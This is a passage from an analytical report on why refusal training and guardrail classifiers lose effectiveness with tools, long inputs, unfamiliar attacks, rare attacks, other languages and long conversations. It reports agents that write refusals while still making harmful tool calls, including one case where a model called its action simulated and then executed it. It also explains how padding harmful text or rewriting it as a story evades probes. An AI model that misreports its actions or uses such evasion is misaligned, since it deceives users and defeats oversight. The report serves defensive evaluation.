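To test whether the weak signal was causing the unsafe calls, the researchers set it in each run with tools to its value in the matching chat run. This prevented 90% of the unsafe calls in Gemma, but only 34% in Command-R, 24% in Qwen, 20% in Mistral and 13% in Llama. Gemma had made few unsafe calls even without this change. Because some unsafe calls remained in every model, the weaker signal was not the whole explanation.

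In most of the runs that became safe, the model stopped calling tools instead of making a safer call. Of the calls the models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe. Strengthening the signal further could remove nearly all the unsafe calls, but at those strengths the models also stopped making many harmless calls or produced garbled text.

The signal predicted unsafe calls better in Llama than in the other models, even though tools hadn't weakened it in Llama and restoring it helped Llama least. A weak signal can therefore predict which requests a model is likely to act on without explaining why the model acts more often when it has tools. Llama's rate of unsafe calls also differed widely within the paper, at 29% of harmful requests in the main results and 61% in this test.

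### A changed role or a missing support factor?

The evidence fits two readings. The first is that refusal training plays a different causal role once a model has tools. In chat, it works by replacing harmful text with a refusal, but a model with tools can write a refusal and still make the harmful call. In one of the transcripts that Gupta and colleagues published, Gemma described its search of a restricted legal file as only simulated and added, "I will *not* actually execute it," but made the real call in the same turn.

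Measurements by Rodríguez and colleagues support this reading. When tools were present, the models' activations still differed between harmful and harmless tasks. But at the same measured level of harmfulness, the models were much more likely to refuse in chat than with tools, and the difference was largest for the tasks with the lowest measured harmfulness. Whatever turns recognition of harm into a refusal seems to work differently when a model has tools.

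On the second reading, the mitigation has the same role in tool use but lacks a support factor. In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that the format of the tool descriptions may explain what is missing. Developers usually describe tools to a model in a structured format with brackets and field names. The researchers measured how well a refusal signal taken from chat separated harmful requests from harmless ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was 0.93 in chat and 0.74 when the model had structured tool descriptions. Rewriting the same descriptions as plain text raised the AUC to 0.89, while keeping the structure but replacing the words with nonsense gave 0.78. The researchers suggest that training on tool use may have taught models to treat the format as a cue to act.

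Pan and colleagues used this finding to build a safeguard. The model first judges the request with the tools described in plain text, and the software passes the request to the agent only if the model judges it safe. Across four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash, the safeguard raised the average refusal rate for harmful tasks from 24% to 71%. The same check with structured descriptions raised it to 45%, so a little under half of the gain came from adding a check and the rest from the plain-text format. GPT-5.4-mini instead refused more harmful tasks with structured descriptions (66%) than with plain text (57%), but it also handled fewer tasks correctly overall, apparently because it blocked more harmless ones.

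This result doesn't settle which reading is right. The safeguard changes the format, but it also makes whether the agent acts depend on the model's written verdict, much as what happens in chat depends on whether the model writes a refusal. An operator could describe that as supplying a missing support factor or as adding a new mitigation.

Whether the second premise is true depends partly on what counts as the mitigation. If the mitigation is the written refusal, the premise is false wherever the tool call itself does the harm. If it is the training behind the refusal, the premise is probably true in the weak sense that Cartwright and Hardie require, because models with tools still treat harmful requests differently from harmless ones. The seven models that Nawal and colleagues tested fetched a page for 95% to 100% of harmless requests but for only 8% to 90% of harmful requests with the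 same link. Further training to refuse in text also reduced harmful calls in some of these models, which suggests that the training can affect actions, but much less reliably than it affects what models write.

Each reading also suggests a different remedy. If a support factor is missing, an operator can try to supply it by changing the tool descriptions or the instructions. If the role has changed, the operator needs a control on the tool call itself, such as a refund limit enforced by the software. Cartagena and Teixeira tested this kind of enforcement by blocking forbidden calls and removing personal data from tool results. With a neutral system prompt, this reduced the share of runs that leaked personal data by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. It did not detectably change how often the models attempted forbidden calls.

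### What safety instructions change

The cheapest support factor to try is a reminder in the system prompt. Gupta and colleagues compared a neutral prompt with one that stressed safety and one that encouraged tool use. The conditioned divergence under each, without added pressure, was:

| Model | Neutral | Safety | Encouraging tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 39% | 58% |
| Mistral-7B | 25% | 23% | 49% |
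| Llama-3.1-70B | 37% | 11% | 25% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 25% | 3% | 20% |
| Command-R-7B | 8% | 4% | 18% |

The safety prompt almost closed the gap for Gemma but hardly helped Mistral. Nawal and colleagues also got mixed results from a warning in the system prompt, a tool description that discouraged unsafe calls, and the two combined. These reduced harmful page fetches by an average of 14 percentage points across six models. With both in place, the models still fetched the page for 6% to 72% of harmful requests.

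In *Mind the GAP*, GPT-5.2 made no forbidden calls in 31% of runs with the neutral prompt and 73% with the safety prompt. Most of the improvement came from using tools less often: the share of runs with no tool use rose from 22% to 67%. When GPT-5.2 did use a tool, it avoided forbidden calls in 11% of runs with the neutral prompt and 15% with the safety prompt.

Calling no tools is a good response to someone who asks for confidential records. But the refund agent has to call its payment tool to serve honest customers, so a reminder that works by discouraging tool calls could also prevent legitimate refunds. The operator would need to measure how the reminder affects both improper and legitimate refunds.

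The protection also depends on the system prompt. When the prompt encouraged GPT-5.2 to use its tools, the share of runs without a forbidden call was only 16%. The same encouragement had the opposite effect on DeepSeek V3.2, raising the share from 21% to 50%, mainly because the model made fewer calls. Cartagena and Teixeira couldn't explain why. An operator who rewrites a system prompt to make an agent more helpful therefore can't assume that its refusals will stay the same, or even predict which way they will change.

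### Larger and newer models

*Behavior Beyond Text* tested five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, far from the strongest available in 2026. Gupta and colleagues scored the tool calls each model produced in a single response but didn't carry them out. A working agent sees the results of its calls and may take many more steps. It could recognise a problem it missed at first, or do harm through a series of calls that each look harmless.

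*Mind the GAP* covers larger models, but developers have replaced several of them since February. More recent results suggest that safety in chat and safety with tools still don't change together. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model gave harmless answers to single chat messages only slightly less often than Claude Opus 5. In agent tests, which Anthropic ran without the additional safeguards it uses in production, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often of the models compared. It also helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks most often, so it may have been more willing to act in general.

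Claude Sonnet 5 changed in the other direction. In June, Anthropic described its overall performance on harmful requests as comparable to Sonnet 4.6's. On tests of cyber-related misuse in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably, but it also refused legitimate ones more often.

These summaries don't pair individual requests in chat with the same requests in tool use, or report how often a model refused a request while also carrying it out, so they are weaker evidence about causal roles than the experiments on smaller models. But someone who had seen only the chat results would have expected both models to behave much like their predecessors when given tools.

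## What guardrail classifiers need in order to work

The second premise is easier to defend for a guardrail than for refusal training. Portcullis can score and block text in the same way whether it came from a chat window or an email. So if a guardrail fails in a new deployment, the first thing to suspect is the third premise, that its support factors are present. Researchers have measured how much three of these factors matter: the length of the input, its resemblance to the guardrail's training data, and how common harmful requests are.

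### Why long inputs hide harmful requests

Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes only on short prompts. They tested them on long prompts, close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens, which they made by placing requests for help with cyberattacks among code from public repositories. The simple averaging probe missed almost all of the long attacks. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, did little better, missing 87.88% of long attacks compared with 9.98% of short ones.

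Harmless text can dilute a harmful request's score when a probe averages over all the tokens in a prompt. Suppose the probe flags any prompt with an average above 0, a harmful request has 100 tokens that each score +5, and every harmless token scores −1. Adding 500 harmless tokens lowers the average to 0, so the probe no longer flags the prompt.

*200 tokens: (100 × 5 − 100 × 1) / 200 = +2*

*900,000 tokens: (100 × 5 − 899,900 × 1) / 900,000 ≈ −1*

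The request and its scores are the same in both prompts, but in the long one they hardly affect the average. In this example, the probe stops working once the prompt is longer than 600 tokens. Giving the harmful tokens more weight only raises the length at which the probe fails. If each harmful token counted 100 times as much as a harmless one, the average would still fall below 0 at about 50,000 tokens.

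One fix is to use the highest score instead of the average, since the highest score in the example is +5 however long the prompt is. Kramár and colleagues built probes that add up several highest scores, each for a different learned pattern. One version caught all the long attacks but also flagged 82.14% of long harmless prompts.

A long prompt gives a probe of this kind many chances to make a mistake. Suppose one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold. If these errors are independent, about one in 5,000 prompts of 200 tokens causes a false alarm, compared with 59% of prompts of 900,000 tokens. The researchers had also chosen each probe's threshold using short prompts, where such errors are rare.

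Rolling windows reduce the problem. The probe averages the scores within every run of ten tokens and then takes the highest of those averages. A single stray token at +5 among nine at −1 gives an average of −0.4, which isn't enough to trigger an alarm, while ten harmful tokens in a row give +5. (The actual probe uses a weighted average within each window.)

| How the probe combines scores | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
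|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Sum of 20 maxima | 9.51% | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Rolling windows | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |

The alternative, shown in the last row, is to train on long prompts as well. On long prompts, this worked slightly better than rolling windows, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones because the activations for long prompts don't fit in the memory of the chips that train the probe.

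The two attention probes have the same design, so the first one's weakness came from its lack of training on long inputs. More training is very unlikely to have fixed the plain average, because each harmful token in the example would need a score of about 9,000 to outweigh the rest of the prompt.

The rolling-window probe fixed the length problem but still lacked other support factors. It missed 26% of attacks that developed over several messages and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as part of a story.

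### How much of the loss is dilution

Guardrails that are themselves language models have a similar weakness. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, tested 13 open guardrails of this kind by hiding a harmful prompt or answer in neutral text from Wikipedia. As the total length increased from 256 to 32,768 words, the average share of harmful inputs that the guardrails caught fell from 76% to 25%.

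In longer inputs, there is more text to process and the harmful part is a smaller share of it. To separate these effects, the researchers made a second set of inputs in which the harmful passage repeats until it fills the whole length. In this set, the share caught fell only from 85% to 68% as length increased. Most of the loss in the first set therefore came from dilution, though length alone also reduced detection.

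A further experiment supports this. The researchers gave six of the guardrails inputs of roughly 8,000 to 32,000 words, with everything hidden except the harmful passage. Detection rose from 48% to 70%.

Individual guardrails differed widely from the average. WildGuard, from the research institute Allen AI, caught 86% of harmful inputs at the shortest length but only 0.1% at the longest, partly because about 40% of its outputs no longer contained a readable verdict. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard fell from 84% to 69%. In prompts of about 16,000 words, the guardrails caught harmful text roughly 31 percentage points more often when it was at the beginning or end than when it was in the middle.

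The guardrail needs the harmful part to be a large enough share of whatever it classifies at once, so "the input is short" is too concrete a description of the support factor. A long document full of harmful instructions may meet this condition, while a fairly short email thread with one fraudulent sentence may not.

An operator can supply this factor by dividing the input into passages, screening each one, and flagging the whole input if any passage is flagged. Chen and colleagues tested this with passages of 64 to 512 words. Like taking the maximum score, screening by passage gives the guardrail more chances to flag a harmless input. The false positive rate was 14% for harmless inputs of 256 words that the guardrails judged whole. For harmless inputs of 32,768 words, it was 35% with 512-word passages and 75% with 64-word passages.

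Those rates may be even higher in real traffic. Before the test, the researchers removed any Wikipedia passage that at least one of a group of guardrails flagged as unsafe, and companies don't screen their incoming email that way.

Chen and colleagues got better results by adjusting passage length to input length and leaving inputs whole where dividing them didn't help. On their main test, this raised a combined measure of how many attacks a guardrail catches and how many of its flags are right from 65 to 82 out of 100. The false positive rate still rose from 17% to 29%, and the longest inputs took almost three times as much processing. Whether the improvement is worth it depends on how much harm false alarms do in the particular deployment.

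### Familiar and unfamiliar attacks

A guardrail learns from examples, so it may work only on new inputs that resemble them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten open guardrails on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new prompts written for the study. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell much less, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

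Young suggests that the Granite model may be a better choice where new attacks are likely, but its accuracy was low to begin with. It caught only about half of the harmful prompts overall and misclassified about a third of the harmless ones. In 11% of its responses, it answered the prompt instead of classifying it.

Another problem with the comparison is that accuracy includes harmless prompts that a guardrail correctly allows. More than a third of the public prompts were harmless, but only 10 of the 145 new ones were. Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B scored 26 points lower on the new prompts, although Young's totals imply that it caught between a fifth and just over a quarter of the harmful prompts in both sets. Its accuracy fell because it allowed most prompts and few of the new ones were harmless.

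This doesn't explain Qwen3Guard's result. By the same calculation, Qwen3Guard caught about 91% of the harmful public prompts but at most 49 of the 135 harmful new ones (36%).

### Contamination or failure to generalise?

Young suspects contamination, meaning that Qwen3Guard's training data included the public test prompts or close copies of them, but acknowledges that the study can't prove it. If the data was contaminated, the 91.0% would partly measure memory, which is a fault of internal validity. The guardrail may instead have learned to recognise openly harmful requests, but with a skill that didn't extend to new kinds of attack, which would be a failure of external validity.

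The new prompts also differed in kind from those in public collections, many of which openly ask for something harmful, such as malicious software. Young's prompts disguise their purpose as business or research, and Young notes that they may favour styles of attack that were expected to succeed. Some are ambiguous. In one, someone claiming to work for a supplier asks, "What's the process for accessing your vendor database?" Whether that is an attack depends on who is asking, which a guardrail can't determine if it sees only the message.

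*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) shows that performance can fall without contamination. Fomin trained probes to recognise malicious prompts using 18 public collections. On new prompts from the same collections as the training prompts, the AUC was an almost perfect 0.996. It was 0.912 when Fomin left a whole collection out of training and tested the probe on it, repeating this for each collection in turn. The probes hadn't trained on the test prompts in either case, so memorisation can't explain the difference.

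Probes also misclassified harmless inputs more often when they came from a collection left out of training. One of the collections consists of ordinary emails from the energy company Enron. A probe trained on some of these emails flagged about 1% of the others as malicious, compared with 17% when its training included none of them.

Some collections were entirely harmful and others entirely harmless, so a probe could score well by learning where a prompt came from. If every email in the training data is harmless, the probe can learn to treat emails as safe. Such a filter would be useless to the refund agent, whose attackers write emails. Fomin found that a classifier could identify a prompt's collection 96.6% of the time, so a probe could have used the same clues. But removing 14 features that seemed to act as shortcuts barely changed the results, because other features made up for them.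 Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

In the six collections where Fomin compared accuracy directly, leaving the collection out lowered accuracy by 1 to 25 points. Qwen3Guard's drop was more than twice the largest of these. Contamination could explain some of the difference, but so could the unusual difficulty of Young's prompts. Either way, a customer who expects disguised requests should give more weight to the 33.8% than to the 91.0%. If the problem is contamination, the developer needs fresh test prompts to find out how good the guardrail really is, whereas a failure to generalise calls for more varied training data.

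### Training on long sessions

A classifier can miss more harm in short inputs than in long ones. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe for Reflection's model Beam on more than a million labelled passages, most of them from long agent sessions. The probe updates a running memory as it reads, so it doesn't have to average over the whole session. In new sessions, it caught 93.1% of the harmful passages overall and 94.7% of the users' harmful requests. With the same threshold, it caught only 78.7% of the requests in a separate benchmark of single cyberattack requests.

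The single requests may have been harder to recognise, since three general-purpose language models used as classifiers also did worse on them. But the models lost about 4 to 9 points, compared with 16 for the probe, so part of the probe's loss probably came from the change in the kind of input. The reverse happened with another probe, which learned from short prompts and failed on long ones.

A guardrail can miss more harm in real traffic than in generated attacks even when its training data includes some real traffic. Alfano and colleagues used both sessions generated with an automated attacker and sessions from actual deployment. At the stricter of their two thresholds, the probe detected 92.1% of the harmful generated sessions but only 72.7% of the harmful deployment sessions. A vendor that tested the probe only on generated attacks would have overestimated how well it works in deployment.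 Tests may also overstate how well a guardrail works in languages that its training data barely covers.

### When attacks are rare

As the earlier example with Portcullis showed, most of a filter's flags can be wrong when attacks are rare, even if its error rates haven't changed. Statisticians call the share of flags that are right precision:

*Precision = (catch rate × share harmful) / (catch rate × share harmful + false positive rate × share harmless)*

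If a filter catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, the results for a million requests are:

| Harmful requests | Attacks flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

A test set in which half the prompts are harmful would give a precision of almost 99%.

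*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper about predicting violent crime, shows that for at least half of any classifier's flags to be right, the ratio of its catch rate to its false positive rate must be at least the ratio of harmless cases to harmful ones. When 1 case in 100 is harmful, that ratio is 99, so the filter in the example, with a ratio of 90, is slightly too low. When 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, the ratio must be at least 9,999, so a filter that catches 90% of attacks could flag only about one harmless request in 11,000.

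The frequency of attacks is a support factor when the filter sends suspicious requests to human reviewers. Its success then depends on the reviewers taking the flags seriously, and they may not if they have to read more than a hundred to find one real attack. A filter that blocks requests automatically stops 90% of attacks however rare they are, but when attacks are rarer, it blocks more customers for each attack it stops, about 111 in the last row.

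When attacks are rare, the operator may also raise the threshold to get fewer false alarms, which lowers the catch rate. In an earlier analysis, Kramár and colleagues treated a false alarm on ordinary traffic as 50 times as bad as a missed attack, instead of 10 times. With the resulting threshold, the rolling-window probe flagged only 0.37% of long harmless prompts but missed 16.71% of short attacks and 9.96% of long ones, compared with 8.58% and 3.03% in their main results.

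### Which harmless requests?

The false positive rate also depends on the traffic. Alfano and colleagues' probe used a threshold meant to flag about 5% of harmless sessions. It flagged 5.44% of the harmless sessions in their main test, many of which involved cybersecurity, but only 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. A company that writes business software might get far fewer false alarms than the main test suggests, and a company whose customers all work in security might get more.

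*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measures how much precision depends on how common attacks are and how difficult the harmless cases are. One detector, which looks for agents that are following an attacker's instructions, had a respectable AUC of 0.879. With attacks in 2% of cases and a threshold meant to catch 80% of them, only 7.6% of its flags were right. The harmless cases were a mix of ordinary and deliberately difficult ones. Precision was 11.7% with only the ordinary ones and 3.9% with only the difficult ones. If attacks made up 0.1% of cases, precision with the original mix would be 0.4%, or one real attack in 250 flags.

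*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which covers defences against impersonation and fraud, recommends estimating false alarms from the deployment's own harmless traffic. This is easy for most operators, who have plenty of harmless traffic even if they have never seen an attack. The paper also recommends calculating precision for a range of plausible attack frequencies, because operators rarely know how common attacks are.

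The paper also suggests checking only important decisions, where attacks are more common. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 emails to the refund agent is fraudulent, and that 1 in 100 would lead to a large refund, including all the fraudulent ones. If the filter in the table checks only the emails that would lead to a large refund, 1 in 100 of those is an attack, and precision rises from 0.9% to 48%. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because an honest request for a large refund looks more like fraud than an ordinary email does.

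Another option is to send uncertain cases to a second, more accurate classifier. Kramár and colleagues used a probe for the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower estimated error than either classifier alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. But the second classifier can't correct mistakes in cases the probe treats as clear. In the dilution example, the long prompt scores close to −1, like a prompt with no harmful tokens, so an averaging probe would treat it as clearly harmless and let it through.

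### Finding the missing factor

An operator who knows why a guardrail fails can work out which factor to supply and which to design around. Suppose the customer sends a copy of the refund agent a fraudulent instruction inside a long email thread, and Portcullis misses it. The customer can then send the same instruction by itself. If Portcullis catches it, the surrounding text probably diluted it in the first test. Screening each message separately should help, but the customer would then have to measure the false alarms again.

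If the filter misses the instruction even when the instruction is shown alone, splitting the thread would add false alarms without solving the problem. The filter may never have learned to recognise this kind of fraud. If so, the vendor could train it on examples from refund emails. Until then, the customer could require a manager's approval for large refunds, which doesn't depend on the filter.

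The filter might also flag the email correctly, but the refund still goes out because a reviewer has stopped reading the alerts. Better detection wouldn't help much there. The customer would help more by limiting the filter to emails that could trigger a large payment, so that the reviewer has fewer alerts to read and a larger share of them are real.

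## Languages and users

Suppose the company with the refund agent starts selling in Kenya and Thailand. The model, the filter and the payment tools stay the same, but customers now write in Swahili and Thai.

In 2023 and 2024, several groups translated harmful requests and found that models often answered requests in other languages that they refused in English. The problem was worst in low-resource languages, which have little text for training models. One group also found that safety training helped less in these languages. Newer studies only partly support the conclusion these results suggest, that safeguards are strongest in English and weaker in languages with less training text.

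### Separating the causes of a failure

A high attack success rate in Swahili could mean that the model is weak everywhere, that it is weak in Swahili, or that a few of the translated requests are unusual. To separate these causes, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, borrowed a method from educational testing called item response theory. Examiners use it to estimate pupils' ability and questions' difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Here the AI models are the pupils, the harmful prompts are the questions, and a safe response counts as a right answer:

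*Probability of a safe response = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])*

The function *σ* turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The other terms are:

- *θ*, the model's overall robustness.
- *δ*, how much more or less robust this model is in this language than in English.
- *β*, how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English.
- *γ*, how much difficulty the language adds to every prompt.
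- *τ*, the prompt-specific gap, which is any extra difficulty that this prompt has in this language.
- *α*, how sharply the prompt separates robust models from weak ones.

Suppose a model has a robustness of 1.5, a prompt has a hardness of 0, *α* is 1 and *δ* is 0. In English, the model responds safely 82% of the time. If another language adds 0.3 to the difficulty of every prompt, the rate falls to 77%. If this prompt also has a gap of 2 in that language, the rate falls to 31%. Someone who saw only the 31% might retrain the model in the whole language, even though most of the drop is specific to this prompt.

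The data alone can't separate all these terms, because raising a language's *γ* by 1 and lowering every *τ* in that language by 1 would give the same predictions. The researchers therefore set the language terms to zero in English, used 40 prompts that seemed about equally hard in every language as fixed points, and assumed that most other gaps were close to zero unless the results indicated otherwise. The estimated gaps depend partly on these choices. With other languages as the reference, the lists of the 100 largest gaps overlapped far more than chance would predict, but were still quite different.

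### Least safe in English

Zhang and colleagues tested 61 model configurations on 315 harmful prompts in ten languages. They collected ten responses to each prompt in each language from every configuration, about 1.9 million in all, and used GPT-5.2 to score them. English was the least safe language overall, and 22 of the 61 configurations were less safe in English than in any other language tested.

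The 61 configurations come from 16 models, most of them run with several settings for how random their answers are. The 22 include all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. The finding hardly matters for DeepSeek, whose attack success rate was only about 3% across all languages, but it matters a lot for Grok, where attacks succeeded 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, which is consistent with the early studies.

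The researchers checked whether Grok looked safer in Bengali only because it didn't understand the requests. They found signs of incomprehension in about 2% of its responses in English and three low-resource languages, and removing those responses changed the attack success rates by less than one percentage point.

In a repeat of the analysis with a second set of prompts, 22 configurations were again least safe in English, this time out of 53, but eight GPT configurations had replaced eight Grok ones. Whether a model is least safe in English therefore depends on what people ask as well as on the model.

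Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, found the same kind of reversal in open models. They built prompts in up to 60 languages from two English collections, HarmBench and WildGuard. These are the attack success rates for five of the models, with the translated figures averaged over all the languages:

| Model | HarmBench, English | HarmBench, translated | WildGuard, English | WildGuard, translated |
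|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 2.8% | 10.7% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 3.2% | 14.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 6.7% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

A developer who tested Olmo on HarmBench in English would have found no successful attacks. Llama was weakest in English on both collections, and Gemma was weaker in English on one and stronger on the other. The English figures are for the original requests, while the translated prompts also had some key words replaced, so language may not explain all of the difference. Still, it would be hard to predict the translated results from the English ones.

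National AI safety institutes and other government bodies tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, with people checking the answers (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*). They reported the more conventional result that safeguards were slightly weaker in other languages than in English, usually by no more than 10 to 15%. But the order of the languages depended on the type of harm. Resistance to jailbreaks was generally weaker outside English, whereas on privacy both models did worse in English than in several other languages. For Swahili, the two models' results differed by up to 31 percentage points, so a company's choice of model could matter more than the language.

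The three studies reach different conclusions about whether English is usually the safest language, probably in large part because they tested different sets of models. Grok makes up more than a quarter of the configurations in Zhang and colleagues' data, and the institutes tested only two models, mostly in single runs. In all three studies, the effect of language depends on the model and the kind of request, so a company can't estimate a model's safety in Swahili by subtracting a standard amount from its English results.

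### Predicting a language that nobody has tested

Zhang and colleagues also predicted the results in each of the ten languages by fitting the model to data from the other nine. The average AUC was 0.875, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Predictions based only on how often each AI model had been safe in the other languages had an AUC of 0.701. Most of the improvement came from knowing which prompts were hard.

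Here, adding the prompt-specific gaps left the AUC at 0.875, because nobody can estimate the gaps for a language before testing in it. When the researchers instead held back a random fifth of the results, they had some data for every language, and the gaps raised the AUC from 0.887 to 0.939.

An AUC of 0.875 is encouraging, but AUC measures only whether the predictions are in the right order. If Thai made every prompt much harder to handle safely, the order would hardly change and the AUC could be just as high, even though many more attacks would succeed. The company could use such a model to decide which attacks to try first in Thai, but it would have to try some to find out how many work.

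### What translated prompts can hide

Most multilingual tests start from English prompts, and translation can change what a prompt asks. In the collection that Zhang and colleagues used, the Bengali version of a question about how to "hot-wire" a car asks how to warm one up. The study counted only 43% of models' responses to this prompt as safe, and the prompt had one of the largest gaps in the study. At least some of the responses counted as unsafe may have been harmless explanations of how to warm up a car.

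Native speakers rated 945 of the Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations and found noticeable problems in 11% of them. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in the gaps between languages, so bad translation isn't the main reason results differ. It can still produce a few extreme results, and people are most likely to notice those.

A perfectly translated prompt can also be a poor test if it doesn't fit the speakers' culture. The native speakers looked at 30 well-translated prompts with unusually large gaps and found a cultural mismatch in 12. One prompt asked for somebody's US Social Security number, which has no equivalent in some countries. A Bengali speaker who wanted to misuse personal data would probably ask for something else.

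To approximate what people might actually ask, Neuwinger and colleagues removed the harmful words from each English prompt, translated the remaining template, and filled the blanks with either generic harmful terms or local ones, such as the name of an extremist group from the region. The localized prompts succeeded less often than the generic ones against most of the leading models. But when they kept the rest of the wording fixed, the two kinds succeeded about equally often, and fewer than half of the harmful behaviours produced by either kind were produced by both. Two sets of prompts can therefore have the same average success rate while revealing different faults, and a company that used only translated prompts would miss the faults that depend on local names.

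AI judges can also have trouble with other languages. In the institutes' test, the AI judge and the human annotators disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. In the most common kind of disagreement, the answer began with a warning and then gave harmful help, and the judge accepted it because of the warning. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models tended to avoid a direct no, which would seem impolite, so a program that searches for blunt refusal phrases could count a polite refusal as a success for the attacker. Zhang and colleagues' judge agreed with people more often, on 93% to 97% of answers, but their two evaluators relied on Google Translate for most of the languages and might have missed the same subtleties as the judge.

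A guardrail can inherit these problems from its training data. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) trained a small guardrail on 13 languages so that it would work in 100. They machine-translated both the training examples and the non-English tests. Good results on these tests are evidence that the guardrail recognises harmful text translated from English, and somewhat weaker evidence that it recognises harmful text written by Swahili speakers.

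### Does safety training reach other languages?

If refusal training works by teaching a model to recognise harm, and the model represents harm similarly in every language, training in some languages should help in others. When Neuwinger and colleagues trained several open models on refusals and harmless answers in many languages, the success rate of attacks fell nearly as much in languages left out of the training as in those included.

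For the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, the attack success rate on HarmBench fell from 21.5% to 2.9%, but the share of harmless requests it refused rose from 2.7% to 19.8%. That increase may be overstated, because human raters judged only 65% of the supposedly harmless prompts to be harmless. An 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus improved on both measures but became worse at mathematics.

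Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, reached a less hopeful conclusion about another safety problem, sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. They tested six smaller open models in 38 languages and found that sycophancy was 11 to 36 percentage points more common in languages almost absent from the models' training than in well-covered ones. Two models with training aimed at particular low-resource languages, Gemma 3 and the Indian model Sarvam-M, were hardly more sycophantic in the low-resource group than in well-covered languages, but both became much more sycophantic in the languages that this training had left out.

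These findings don't necessarily conflict. Neuwinger and colleagues trained models and measured the change, which is better evidence about what training does than a comparison of models that differ in many ways. Shah and colleagues also compared the probabilities each model assigned to two ready-made answers, one agreeing with the user and one not, instead of having the models write their own. But refusing an obviously harmful request may also carry over more easily than disagreeing with a mistaken customer. The refund agent has to do both, for example when someone wrongly insists that a refund is due.

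### Long conversations

Even people who write in the same language use a model differently. Some ask one question and leave, while others talk to it for hours. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges than in long ones, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For instance, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules many messages later.

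Two months later, OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that its latest models had improved and were over 95% reliable in a new set of long conversations, which it had chosen because models were likely to fail in them. OpenAI warned that error rates in its tests don't represent ordinary traffic. The standard for judging responses is also somewhat uncertain, since the clinicians who rated them agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

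OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes a further fix. A separate model writes short notes about earlier signs of serious danger, and ChatGPT can use them later, even in a new conversation. OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT to use such context. The company reported that safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations involving suicide or self-harm, but it didn't give the starting rate. If the figure means 50% more safe responses, the starting rate was at most about two-thirds. That would mean this test was much harder than the one on which OpenAI had reported 95%, and that the earlier success hadn't carried over to all long conversations.

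### The same distress, spread out

Length may not be the most important difference between long and short conversations. In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) kept the length constant at 21 user messages. The messages were about everyday tasks, such as cooking pasta or replying to a friend, with five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse added. One sign of depression was "sorry slow, not sleeping well". One version had all five signs in the last message, and the other had one in every fifth message.

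Support workers from a mental health service in London had helped write the signs, and two of them decided how strongly a model ought to respond in each case. Their standards ranged from gently suggesting support to setting the task aside and dealing with the person's safety first. The table gives the share of conversations in which each model's last reply met the standard:

| Model | Signs together | Signs spread out |
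|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

The support workers applied nearly the same standard when the signs were spread out. Only one of them expected a weaker response, in one of the nine scenarios. A person who mentions sleeping badly, then skipping meals, then avoiding friends is in as much trouble as someone who mentions all three at once.

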